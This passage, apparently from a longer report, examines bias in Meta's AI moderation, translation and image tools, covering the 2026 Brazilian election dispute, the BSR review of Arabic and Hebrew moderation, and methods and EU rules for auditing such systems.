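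The first repair didn't work immediately. Jornal de Brasília's *IA da Meta diz ter tomado medidas, mas continua criando imagens* (2026) reported early that afternoon that the tool was still drawing Flávio but not Lula. The next day Meta told the president of the electoral court that it had improved the filters, according to Executive Digest's *Meta diz à Justiça Eleitoral do Brasil ter aperfeiçoado filtros de IA* (2026).

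A few more requests could have tested Meta's account. The BBC changed the name and number together when it switched candidates, so requests pairing "Lula" with 22 and "Flávio" with 13 would have shown whether the number mattered. A better test would have been to request a seafood restaurant logo using the word *lula*, which is Portuguese for "squid". A crude list of blocked names would stop that request, whereas a filter that had learned to recognise politicians from context might allow it.

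The translation error could therefore stem from training data, while Meta attributes the difference in pictures to a filter rule. If Meta is right, more balanced training pictures would not have affected that difference.

### Five letters, and other faults in the leaked records

Pictures and translations were a small part of the dispute. On 16 October the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported leaked messages in which Meta employees acknowledged that restrictions had kept Lula's accounts from promoting some posts. The engineers blamed system failures. According to Brasil de Fato's *Meta reconhece, em mensagens internas, prejuízo a Lula* (2026), employees also acknowledged in the messages that Instagram's search had improperly suggested Flávio's profile.

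A second leak contained an example of bias that involved no training data. *Novos documentos internos da Meta registram falhas no perfil de Lula* (Dias, 2026) describes a rule in Instagram's search that required at least five matching characters to find a candidate's account. The rule named no candidate and would have looked neutral to the engineer who wrote it, but "Lula" has only four letters, so people who typed the president's name correctly could not find his account.

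Meta identified the problem between 6 and 10 October, and an employee reported it again on 20 October. According to the same records, videos from Lula's account were shortened to six seconds when users shared them to their stories, with no conclusive explanation. The records also include an unexplained "custom filter" on comments, but an account's own managers can set such filters, so it is not evidence of interference by Meta.

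Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors differed by candidate, which in their view undermined Meta's explanation. No single error is enough to support that conclusion, because a rule written without either candidate in mind, such as the five-character rule, can still harm only one of them. The objection is stronger when applied to the whole list of errors. If five unrelated faults were each equally likely to hurt either candidate, the chance that all five would hurt Lula would be 1 in 32, or about 3%.

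But a short, famous nickname could explain both the refused logos and the failed searches. The faults were also not a random sample, because Lula's campaign had reason to collect errors that hurt Lula and no reason to look for others. Flávio's campaign later joined the case and said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. A fair count would start from Meta's full log of faults affecting either campaign.

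### What the electoral court could decide

On 15 October the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. The court found Meta's first response insufficient and on 19 October gave the company 24 hours to prove that it had restricted neither candidate. Meta's reply listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts. Lula won the runoff on 25 October with 51.8% of the valid votes.

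Meta filed further figures on 6 November. Terra's *Meta diz ao TSE que posts de Lula alcançaram 1,5x mais pessoas* (2026) reports that, by Meta's count, posts from Lula's campaign accounts reached 1.5 times as many people within 24 hours as posts from Flávio's. In a comparison that also included two allies on each side, content against Lula got 1.13 times as many views as content in his favour.

These numbers count against a general plan to suppress Lula's reach, but they don't show what it would have been without the faults. A sitting president might normally have had twice his opponent's audience. Meta told the press that reach depends on factors such as how often a campaign posts and how users respond, so comparing the candidates' reach can't prove either equal treatment or bias. Reach also isn't evidence of how the translator or the image filter worked.

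On 10 November, the court unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais for complying late and incompletely with its orders. The fine covered three days at 500,000 reais and six at a million. Macia (2026), in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens*, reports that the judges criticised Meta for submitting reports in English and making generic statements that were hard to check. They refused to raise the fine to ten million.

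The ruling's official summary, TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000*, reports Meta's data showing that before the corrections its AI tool had refused 24.7% of requests relating to Flávio and 98.1% of those relating to Lula. A request relating to Flávio was about 40 times as likely to succeed (75.3% against 1.9%). If Meta meant to block requests about both candidates, its filter caught nearly all of those about Lula but missed about three-quarters of those about Flávio.

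That is a much bigger failure than "loophole" suggests, but it still fits Meta's explanation. A filter that caught "Bolsonaro" and missed "Flávio" would produce roughly this result if a quarter of the requests included the surname. A breakdown of the refused requests by wording could confirm or refute this explanation, but the summary doesn't include one. It also doesn't mention translation.

The judges could not investigate the cause much further because this type of case follows a fast procedure that does not allow experts to examine the software. They made no finding that Meta had meant to help Flávio, since that would require stronger proof than this procedure could produce. They also kept the technical documents about the algorithms sealed, even from Lula's campaign.

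The diagnosis could matter a good deal in a separate suit, filed on 21 October, in which Lula's campaign asked the court to annul Flávio's candidacy and bar him from standing for eight years over Meta's unequal treatment, according to Terra's *Lula pede ao TSE cassação e inelegibilidade de Flávio por 8 anos* (2026). If a search rule with a five-letter minimum caused that treatment, it would be strange to punish Flávio, who had no part in writing the rule.

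### No Kings and the bot detector

In the same month, on 17 October, Instagram suspended the account of the American No Kings coalition for about 90 minutes, at the height of its national day of protest. This also looked like political censorship, but Meta's Andy Stone first blamed an unusually high rate of activity, such as posting and commenting, and not what anyone had written.

The next day he gave a different explanation, quoted in *Recent mistakes highlight the risks of AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). He said the spike was mainly in reading, by a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The tool had gone through profiles, posts and hashtags in bursts, at about four times the earlier volume. Meta's security systems detected the activity and mistakenly took the account offline because the pattern resembled a bot's.

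If this explanation is right, a gardening account with the same bursts of reading would also have been suspended, and Meta's logs could show whether such accounts were. The bot detector may have learned from examples, but they would be examples of traffic rather than of political speech. The overnight change in explanation also shows that a company's first explanation can be unreliable even when given in good faith. The new explanation covers only the suspension. The coalition also reported that posts with its hashtag and posts about early voting seemed restricted across Meta's platforms, which a bot detector acting on one account would not explain.

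### Is "biased data" too convenient?

A reasonable objection to blaming training data for failures like these is that it obscures the company's decisions to release the tool, how much to test it and how many staff to keep. The Brazilian case supports this objection. Meta knew both candidates' names and ballot numbers, and the BBC found the gap in the filter with a handful of requests. Employees had already known about the search problem for at least ten days when a colleague reported it again. One employee told Dias anonymously that the company had not treated the problems with enough urgency.

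The role of staffing is harder to judge. Facebook had a "war room" of more than two dozen experts for the 2018 elections, and much of the work has since moved to software. In an October 2026 report, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, said that platforms had disclosed little about how their automated systems work or how they test them. Wallace quotes its conclusion that relying mainly on such systems in a fast-moving election "remains an untested proposition". That is a good reason to test them, but it doesn't show that the old war room would have caught the missing first name.

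The objection goes too far if it treats data as a mere excuse. No staff could read billions of translations a day, and better examples can prevent thousands of errors that no reviewer would ever see. Companies also have other convenient explanations besides "biased data". In Brazil, Meta spoke of technical errors, which also suggests that nobody made a decision, although someone certainly chose the five-character rule.

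Data defects also come from decisions, such as which text to collect and whether to pay labellers who know the dialect. So for any failure, it helps to ask both whether better data would have prevented it and whether a different decision about release or review would have. Either would probably have prevented WhatsApp from generating images of armed Palestinian children, since Meta could have added more ordinary photographs of Palestinian children and switched the feature off in the meantime.

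## How can these systems be tested for bias?

The BBC found the gap in Meta's image filter with only a few requests, but the public was already using the tool by then. A platform can look for such faults much earlier, starting with the model's training data.

### Describing and counting the data

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) that every dataset come with a document explaining why its makers built it, what it contains, how they collected it and which uses they recommend. They borrowed the idea from the electronics industry, where even simple components come with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. The format has over fifty questions, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). One, listed in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), is whether a dataset about people identifies subpopulations,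 for example by gender or race.

A data statement is a similar document for text. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) lists its elements, including the language variety, the backgrounds of the writers and labellers, and the genre and topic of the texts. The entry for language variety would show, for instance, whether a collection of "Arabic" included any Palestinian chat messages.

A good statement also lists the dataset's weaknesses. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) reports in its statement that four speakers of the dialect rewrote its texts in mainstream English, and that some of the tweets may not come from African Americans. The statement for *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), a set of sentences for measuring social bias in language models, shows that everyone who wrote or checked the sentences was in the United States. Anyone planning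 to use the set for Nigerian English can therefore see that it relies on judgments made in another country.

Fully documenting a dataset takes a lot of work. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* includes full datasheets for three popular datasets but uses a shorter format for its larger collection, where full datasheets were impractical. It takes less work to have software count the examples in each language and dialect, and how often each nationality appears beside words for weapons. Speakers of the dialects should check a sample of the dialect labels, since these are often wrong. A low count is only a warning of possible bias, so the platform still has to test the finished model.

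### Changing one word at a time

Changing one word in an input can help trace a single failure. A paired-input test repeats this with many pairs of inputs that differ only in a nationality, religion or name, such as "my Muslim neighbour is a dentist" and "my Christian neighbour is a dentist".

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) used this method for an outside audit of five moderation services that companies sell or give away, including OpenAI's, Amazon's and Perspective. The researchers swapped 34 terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant ones in 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on real posts. The word "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a platform removed posts at a threshold of 0.70, that increase would be enough to remove a harmless post that otherwise scored 0.50. Terms for Latino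 people usually scored slightly lower than terms for white people.

Swapping identity terms works as a test only if both versions are equally harmless. Swapping the religions in a sentence about a hijab, for example, would change more than the religion. The test can also miss bias that doesn't depend on the swapped word, so the researchers also measured error rates for each group. Of 400 statements about Jewish people, 200 were harmless, but Google's service flagged 385, so at least 185 of those flags were wrong. It also wrongly flagged many harmless posts about Muslims, although swapping the identity terms had little effect there. The researchers suspect that related words such as "Islam" caused these errors.

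A platform therefore needs both measurements, with separate error rates for each dialect. It should also try several thresholds, since *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that a fixed threshold gave poor results.

An average error rate can hide a complete failure on one kind of post. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) addresses this with 25 to 27 tests in each of ten languages, including some for posts that quote hate speech to object to it. Native-speaking experts wrote its 36,582 test cases by hand, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023). The 2023 paper illustrates the approach with "I hate women", which a classifier should flag, and "I hate pizza", which it shouldn't.

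### A worked audit of a sticker tool

Suppose auditors want to know whether a sticker tool draws harmful pictures more often when prompted with "Palestinian" than with "Israeli". The results below are invented, but a real audit would use the same calculations.

The auditors combine 19 kinds of person, such as "boy", "nurse" and "grandmother", with six endings, including "at school", "at the beach" and a blank. This gives 114 prompts for each nationality. They request ten stickers for every prompt, or 1,140 per nationality.

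Testers define harm before they look at any pictures. A sticker is harmful if it shows a weapon, a wound or an insulting symbol that the prompt didn't request. They also settle borderline cases in advance, such as by deciding that a water pistol doesn't count as a weapon but a realistic toy rifle does. Otherwise a rater might judge the same toy differently depending on who is holding it.

Two people who know the region well enough to recognise an insult then rate all 2,280 stickers separately, in random order and without seeing the prompts. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) analysed 45,000 judgements by nearly 1,500 people and found that raters' backgrounds influenced their decisions, and that on subjective questions the differences were valid views rather than mistakes. The auditors should therefore choose raters from more than one community and publish the raters' disagreements.

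Each rater marks 72 stickers as harmful, and they agree on 60 of these. They also agree that 2,196 are harmless, so they agree on 98.95% of all stickers. That sounds excellent, but two people who each marked 72 stickers at random would agree on 93.88%, simply because most stickers are harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

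κ = (0.9895 − 0.9388) ÷ (1 − 0.9388) ≈ 0.83

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Hartmann and colleagues got about 0.6 when two of them sorted the moderation services' errors into types, so 0.83 is good. If the kappa were 0.3, the auditors would have to rewrite the definition of harm and redo the ratings.

A third person settles the 24 disputed stickers. The final count is 46 harmful stickers for "Palestinian" (4.0%) and 22 for "Israeli" (1.9%), a difference of 2.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.7 to 3.5 points, which excludes zero.

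That range is valid only if the stickers are independent, but ten stickers from one prompt may resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the 1,140 stickers give only as much information as 600 independent ones, and the range widens to between 0.2 and 4.0 points, which only just excludes zero. Using more prompts and fewer repeats would have given a clearer result from the same number of ratings.

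The auditors can conclude that the tool treats the two words differently, but they can't tell why. They should also set a separate limit for each group, because a tool that put weapons in 4% of the stickers for both nationalities would pass a test of equality but still be unfit for release.

The same procedure works for a translation system. The inputs would be harmless sentences in two dialects, and raters who know both languages would count any added threat, insult or false statement as harm. Wordlists could catch added obscenities, but people would have to look for mistranslations like "hurt them".

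### How many tests are enough?

The figure of 1,140 comes from a standard formula for comparing two error rates, p₁ and p₂:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of independent samples needed in each group. The constant 7.85 reflects the common choices of a 5% significance level (the risk of reporting a difference when there is none) and 80% power (the chance of detecting a difference that exists). The test needs more samples when errors are rarer, even if one group's error rate is always double the other's.

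| Error rates to tell apart | Samples per group |
|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | about 80 |
| 4% and 2% | about 1,140 |
| 0.4% and 0.2% | about 11,700 |
| 0.04% and 0.02% | about 118,000 |

When the test concerns wrongful removals, every sample must be a permitted post, because only a permitted post can be a false positive.

Rare failures are also hard to observe even once. If a failure happens with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one in n trials is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs, that chance reaches 95% at about 30,000 trials. A tester who runs 30,000 trials without a failure can conclude only that the rate is probably below one in 10,000.

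A failure rate of one in 10,000 is far too high for a large platform. Meta's *New AI Model Translates 200 Languages, Making Technology Accessible to More People* (2022) reports more than 25 billion translations a day, so that rate would mean 2.5 million bad translations daily. Finding a one-in-a-million failure with 95% confidence would take three million trials. Checking them by hand, at ten seconds each, would take more than 8,000 hours.

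*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes a way to estimate the risk of failures too rare to show up in a small test. Testers estimate how likely each query in a small set is to produce a bad output, measure how the highest probabilities grow as they add queries, and extrapolate to billions of queries. The forecast depends on future queries resembling the tested ones. They might not when a war starts or a name suddenly becomes famous, which is also when a translation error can do the most damage.

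Rare failures can still be predictable, however. Facebook's translator may have mistranslated the worker's greeting every time it appeared, in which case the failure was rare only because the word was rare. A Palestinian tester might type that word in the first hour of testing, even if a million random posts didn't contain it.

### Trials by native speakers

Several recent exercises have used this local knowledge, mostly to test chatbots and other general models rather than platforms' own translators. They rely on red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, or on fixed sets of prompts.

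In November and December 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries, with more than 300 people joining online. They tested four models for cultural stereotypes in English and regional languages while acting as ordinary users, not attackers. The experts found 1,335 biased answers in half a day, 86.1% of them with a single prompt, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, worked particularly well.

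Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the biased answers. That share depends on how many prompts people wrote in each language and how well they knew it, so it doesn't show that the models were more than twice as biased in regional languages. Red teaming is a good way to find failures but a poor way to measure how common they are. The 2026 challenge switched to leaks of private data, so it provides no newer figures on stereotypes.

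*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government AI safety bodies. The testers gave two older models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, a fixed set of prompts involving crime, privacy and similar risks in ten languages, including over 6,000 newly translated prompts. People judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results were usually slightly worse in other languages than in English, but on privacy they were worse in English than in several other languages.

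Most of the results come from a single run with few raters per language. Translation also spoiled some prompts. In one, copying *The Waste Land* was supposed to be a copyright violation, but the Cantonese raters applied Canadian law, under which T.S. Eliot's copyright had already expired.

Writing the prompts locally avoids this problem. Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralis v0.1*, had partners in Bangladesh, India, South Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan write questions about their own laws and customs. Each of the 6,448 prompts combines a short text with a picture. For example, the question "Should I gift this?" and a photograph of a clock are harmless separately, but in Chinese "giving a clock" sounds like a phrase about attending a funeral. *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026), an article by MLCommons, the organisation behind the project, argues that a single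 safe-or-unsafe label hides disagreement about such cases. Raters therefore judged safety and cultural appropriateness separately.

The three tested models' answers varied widely in quality by language. An automated check found serious grammatical errors in 0.6% of the Traditional Chinese answers, at most 1.7% of the English answers, and 18% to 29% of the answers in the other languages.

Agreement between raters also varied widely. On a scale similar to kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, it was above 0.91 in Bangladesh and Singapore but only 0.35 to 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. High agreement can mean that the raters were too alike. Singapore's raters came from Malay and Tamil groups, with no group for the country's Chinese majority.

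MBZUAI's *Why models can’t answer if the question is about Africa in an African language* (2026) describes a test with about 8,000 question-and-answer pairs on local culture in 16 African languages. Each pair is also available in English, which provides a useful control. A model that answers correctly only in English has learned about the culture but not the language, while one that fails in both may have learned neither. Most models did badly, so developers need to know which gap to fill.

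### When another model judges the output

Human rating is slow, so many testers use a language model to judge the outputs. A judge trained on the same kind of web text as the system it tests may miss biases they share. If both associate Palestinians with terrorism, the judge may accept "Palestinian terrorists" as a reasonable translation.

Even if a judge shares none of the tested system's associations, it can hide a difference between groups. Suppose a sticker tool fails for 4% of Palestinian prompts and 2% of Israeli ones. If the judge detects 35% of the failures in the first group and 70% in the second, it will report a failure rate of 1.4% for both, and the tool will appear fair. A larger sample won't help, because the judge will still miss more of the failures in the first group.

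The judge in *Pluralis* combined models from different families, and its developers had tuned its instructions on human ratings. It still missed 61% to 68% of the violations that people had found in the systems that rarely failed. Parrish and colleagues recommend using it to sort cases, not to replace human raters.

In the joint government test, the judge and the human raters disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Japanese has plenty of digital text, so these problems are not limited to languages with little of it. The judge often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

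Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five language models as judges in 25 languages and found their verdicts inconsistent across languages, with an average kappa of about 0.3. Neither larger models nor multilingual training directly solved the problem. Combining several judges made the verdicts more consistent, but the combined verdicts can still be wrong if the judges share an association.

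Researchers have often neglected these checks. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 650 papers that mention LLM judges, but only 33 that used them in multilingual or low-resource settings. Most of the 33 relied on one judge, and the survey found a tendency to trust the judge's verdicts too much.

An automated judge can still help decide which outputs people should review first. But people must also rate a random sample of the outputs it passed, separately for each language and group, because those outputs include every failure it missed.

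### After release

Once a tool is in use, the platform can draw random samples of real outputs and have speakers of each language check them. Each dialect needs a separate sample. If a dialect accounts for 1% of posts, a general sample of 10,000 will contain only about 100 posts in that dialect, too few for most comparisons. For moderation, the sample should include posts the platform left up as well as posts it removed.

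User reports can reveal failures too rare to appear in a test sample of reasonable size. But they are a poor measure of how often failures happen, because users often don't see the translations of their own posts. Engineers can turn each confirmed report into a permanent test, with variations that change the name, dialect or spelling.

Outsiders can test these systems through ordinary accounts, which show them what users see, including the effects of hidden filters and rewritten prompts. Testing moderation this way is awkward because the tester may have to publish abusive posts and may lose the account. Services that accept direct queries are easier to test, but part of Hartmann and colleagues' audit still took two weeks of continuous requests.

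### Varying outputs, updates and known tests

A company can object that an auditor's results don't match what other users get. Parrish and colleagues measured part of this variation by asking models the same questions three times. Depending on the country and language, the safety judgement stayed the same for 80% to 97% of the prompts. A rate based on many outputs averages out variation between repeated answers, but not differences between accounts. Auditors should therefore use several accounts, in different countries and languages, and report the results for each.

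Updates are a more serious problem, because a company can change its model the day after an audit. Hartmann and colleagues repeated two of their three experiments a few months later and got consistent results, so findings don't always go out of date quickly. A platform can also run the same tests before every update and delay the release if any group's results get worse.

Companies can also tune a system to a known test. Meta could block the 114 sticker prompts or train on good answers to them, and the tool might still draw a gun for a prompt outside that set. Auditors can detect this by keeping some prompts secret. If the failure rate falls from 4% to 0.5% on the published prompts but stays at 4% on the secret ones, the company has fixed only the tool's responses to the published prompts.

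Secrecy makes an audit harder to check. Parrish and colleagues withheld the names of their judge models to prevent tuning, but this also keeps outsiders from examining those models for bias. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and the definition of harm from the start, release each set of prompts after use, and write new prompts for the next round.

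## Who audits the platforms, and have audits changed anything?

On 10 May 2021, a Facebook user in Egypt shared an Al Jazeera Arabic report about a threat from the armed wing of Hamas, adding only the word "ooh". Facebook removed the post and later restored it (TRT World, *Facebook Oversight Board*, 2021). The Oversight Board agreed with the restoration and recommended that an independent body examine whether Facebook moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias, including when software made the decisions. Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR, whose September 2022 report is still the most complete outside review of the problem.

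### What BSR found

BSR interviewed Meta's staff and affected people in Israel, Palestine and elsewhere, examined individual removals, and analysed Meta's internal data on Arabic and Hebrew cases. But BSR could not work out how many removals there should have been, because Meta had no figures on how common rule-breaking posts were in Israel or Palestine. BSR also considered the internal data too unreliable to publish, so outsiders can't check its calculations. BSR warns readers not to treat the report as an audit.

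Meta wrongly removed more content per user in Arabic than in Hebrew. Its software also flagged possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate. BSR attributed most of the difference in flagging to Meta's rules on terrorist organisations and to the fact that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. More rule-breaking posts stayed up in Hebrew than in Arabic, partly because Meta had lost Hebrew-speaking reviewers just before the fighting.

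A wrongful removal also added a strike to the user's account, which could make their later posts less visible. The strike stayed unless the user appealed.

BSR found what it called unintentional bias at Meta, in which neutral-looking policies and processes affect some people differently. It found no sign that Meta had deliberately treated either group worse. Meta may have sent Palestinian posts to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect, while Hebrew reviewers were fluent and usually knew the context. Decisions on the Palestinian posts became training data, so the classifier probably learned the reviewers' mistakes. It also probably had fewer examples of Palestinian Arabic, which is less common than other dialects.

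The explanation BSR presented as likely combines label bias with a coverage gap, but BSR published no error rates by dialect. Other causes were unrelated to training data. Meta's rule against praising listed organisations made no exception for their work in government, and Hamas governed Gaza, so even a perfect classifier would have restricted Palestinians more often. A contractor's employee also blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa after copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. The block hid posts about one of Islam's holiest mosques from search results.

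Rights groups welcomed the report but disagreed with it about intent. A joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022) described Meta's censorship of Palestinians as "constant and deliberate". BSR's interviews and company records were a fairly weak test of that charge, since employees rarely admit to prejudice. But misrouted posts and a missing classifier could explain much of the pattern even if no one intended it.

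### What Meta did with the recommendations

BSR made 21 recommendations. Meta promised to carry out ten, partly carry out four and study six. It rejected one, a proposal to fund public research on how counterterrorism law should apply to platforms, according to Lawfare. In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 as implemented, one as in progress and four as closed without further action.

The table shows what happened to those most relevant to language and bias.

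| BSR's recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Send Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect | System launched in November 2024 |
| Assess whether to build a dialect-specific Arabic classifier | Assessment finished by 2023; Meta chose software that identifies dialects |
| Continue work on Hebrew classifiers | Marked complete in 2023 |
| Check the accuracy of Arabic enforcement against dangerous organisations | Meta said it already did this |
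| Control additions to keyword blocklists | New approval process by September 2022 |
| Track hate speech by the group attacked | Dropped in 2025 |
| Publish the number of government requests to remove legal posts | Still in progress in 2025 |

The dialect system is the most important change. Meta studied two years of data and concluded that routing posts by dialect would make decisions on severe violations more precise. It launched the system 26 months after BSR's report and 13 months after the war in Gaza began. Meta (2024) said it had already improved Arabic routing in response to the war, so users may have benefited somewhat earlier. The company expects fewer errors but has not published error rates from before and after the dialect system launched.

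Routing posts to reviewers who know Palestinian Arabic may also help less as language models replace Meta's human reviewers. It could still improve the labels that future classifiers learn from.

BSR had asked Meta only to assess a dialect-specific classifier, so Meta could truthfully mark the item complete without building one. Meta (2023) announced that it would add software to recognise Arabic dialects. The Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh (2023) welcomed this as a dialect-specific classifier, but identifying a post as Palestinian Arabic is a different task from determining whether it is a greeting or a threat.

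A measure marked "complete" may not be in full use. Meta reported success with its Hebrew classifier in September 2023, but it wasn't using the classifier on Instagram comments when the war began the next month, according to the Middle East Institute.

Some changes were more convincing. As of September 2023, Meta knew of no repeat of the #AlAqsa mistake under its new approval process. In January 2024 it narrowed its ban on "praise" for dangerous organisations and allowed more discussion of elections, peace agreements and human rights.

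The Oversight Board pressed for a related change to the rule on "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". Meta had reviewed the rule in 2020 without reaching a decision, according to the Board's *Meta Must Loosen Restriction on Online Speech in Arabic-speaking and Muslim Communities*. Meta later promised to follow the Board's recommendations in full. But changing a rule doesn't automatically correct training data, so a classifier that keeps learning from posts removed under the old rule may continue to enforce it.

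BSR recommended that Meta track hate speech by target because Meta could not tell whether antisemitic posts had increased in May 2021. Meta dropped the tracking because of limited resources and other priorities. Without these figures, Meta cannot show that its systems protect Jews and Muslims equally well.

### The test of October 2023

Meta had not yet fulfilled many of these promises when the war in Gaza began. *Meta's Broken Promises* (Human Rights Watch, 2023) documents 1,050 cases in which Facebook or Instagram suppressed peaceful posts, accounts or comments. All but one involved content supporting Palestine. In more than 300 cases, users showed that they had been unable to appeal.

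The organisation collected cases through its own social media accounts, not by random sampling, so the split of 1,049 to one does not measure bias. But the researchers checked the evidence for each case and excluded those they couldn't assess. The cases are good evidence that wrongful restrictions were numerous, though nobody can calculate an error rate from them.

Most of the posts were in English, so mistakes with Arabic dialects can't explain most of the cases. Human Rights Watch blamed Meta's broad rules on dangerous organisations, its inconsistent exceptions for news, its heavy use of automation and requests from governments. One reposted news report quoted Gaza's health ministry on an Israeli order to evacuate a hospital. Instagram removed it, presumably because the ministry belonged to a Hamas-led government, and better Arabic training data wouldn't prevent that kind of removal.

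Meta told the organisation that its temporary wartime measures could inadvertently limit harmless posts, and that it could not always review everything during busy periods. This describes the difficulty fairly, but BSR had already reported that cases rose up to tenfold on peak days in 2021.

In October 2024 twelve civil society groups wrote to Meta again. In their letter, published in ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), they acknowledged important improvements but called the company's investment insufficient. They asked for the Hebrew classifier's accuracy, precision and recall (the share of rule-breaking posts it catches). Meta had described its work in its updates on BSR's recommendations, and the groups wanted evidence that the work had succeeded.

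### What European law requires

The Board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta, but its broader recommendations don't. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) puts legal force behind some similar demands. It places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU:

- Articles 34 and 35 require them to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and public debate.
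- Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year.
- Article 40 gives researchers access to data for studying those risks.
- Article 42 requires accuracy indicators for automated moderation in each official language of the member states.

The EU's 24 official languages do not include Arabic, Burmese or Kannada, so a platform can comply fully with the language requirement without publishing anything about the languages involved in several of the worst known failures. Many people in France and Germany use Arabic, yet the list leaves it out and includes Maltese, which has around half a million speakers.

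Understandably, a European law doesn't require figures on Kannada posts in India. Omitting Arabic is harder to defend, because errors in Arabic also affect EU residents. Articles 34 and 35 are not limited to official languages, so a platform could examine those errors as a risk to freedom of expression. But those articles give the platform much more freedom over what it measures and publishes.

Article 42 is also about moderation, so it would not produce an error rate for Instagram's translations or WhatsApp's stickers. These could still come up in a risk assessment. The law requires an additional one before a platform launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks being assessed, and automatic translation for every user might well qualify. However, Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that at least three auditors in the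 first round only advised companies to clarify when they would do such an assessment, without saying whether any particular feature should have had one.

### Accuracy figures that are hard to compare

In February 2026 platforms published their first reports in a common EU format, covering July to December 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the reports from the eight largest social platforms. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages. The table shows the overall figures for five of the platforms.

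| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 24 languages |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 24 languages |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 7 languages |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | By country |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | By country |

A classifier can have Facebook's 100% accuracy and still miss almost half of all violations. If 1,000 of a million posts broke a rule, a classifier with Facebook's precision and recall would catch 520 of them, miss 480 and wrongly flag about 22 permitted posts. It would be wrong about only 502 of the million posts, so its accuracy would round to 100%.

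A precision of 96% also leaves many wrongful removals on a large platform. Facebook reported taking 171.8 million actions on its own initiative under its terms in those six months. If 4% were wrong, Facebook would have made about 6.9 million mistakes.

YouTube's recall is so low that the company was probably measuring something different from the others. Figures from the same company can be just as hard to compare over time. In a 2024 report covered by Euronews (2024), TikTok claimed an accuracy of 99.1% for its automated moderation of videos and ads. Its later figure of 91.8% may reflect a new way of measuring accuracy rather than worse software.

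Country figures are a poor substitute for language figures. A Belgian average combines Dutch, French and German with Arabic and every other language people use there. Snapchat, which also reported by country, said that it generally doesn't track the language of posts, or can't because of the type of content. That explanation is reasonable for a photograph without words, but less so for a written comment.

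The EU also runs a public database of individual moderation decisions, which should allow outsiders to check the totals in the platforms' reports. Trujillo and colleagues found serious contradictions between the database and the reports. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but did not mark a single decision in the database as fully automated. INACH, a network of groups that oppose online hate, summarized such reports and found that software had carried out 639,852 of Instagram's 716,246 hate speech removals (89%) without human review. The missing labels make this automated moderation hard for researchers to study.

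Even a good error rate reveals little about the training data. X discloses that it trains its abuse model on violations it detected in the past, but an Arabic speaker can't tell from this whether those past decisions were correct. A platform that checks its classifier against its own reviewers' decisions can also report high precision when the classifier and the reviewers make the same mistake.

Still, the law has led Meta to publish error rates for its automation, which years of recommendations did not. Human Rights Watch complained in 2023 that Meta published none. Meta now publishes them for Irish and Maltese, but the groups that asked for the Hebrew classifier's error rates have no equivalent legal right to them.

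### The auditors' blind spot

The Digital Services Act gives auditors access to all relevant data, including data about algorithms. An auditor could ask for a classifier's training labels and have speakers of each language check them. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found little testing of any kind in the first audit reports, published in late 2024.

EY, which audited Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, declined to give an opinion on the design or operation of their algorithms. For YouTube, it explained this partly by saying that algorithms may contain human biases that cause repeated errors. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their audits of TikTok and LinkedIn. This is a strange reason to decline, because algorithms that may repeat errors should be checked.

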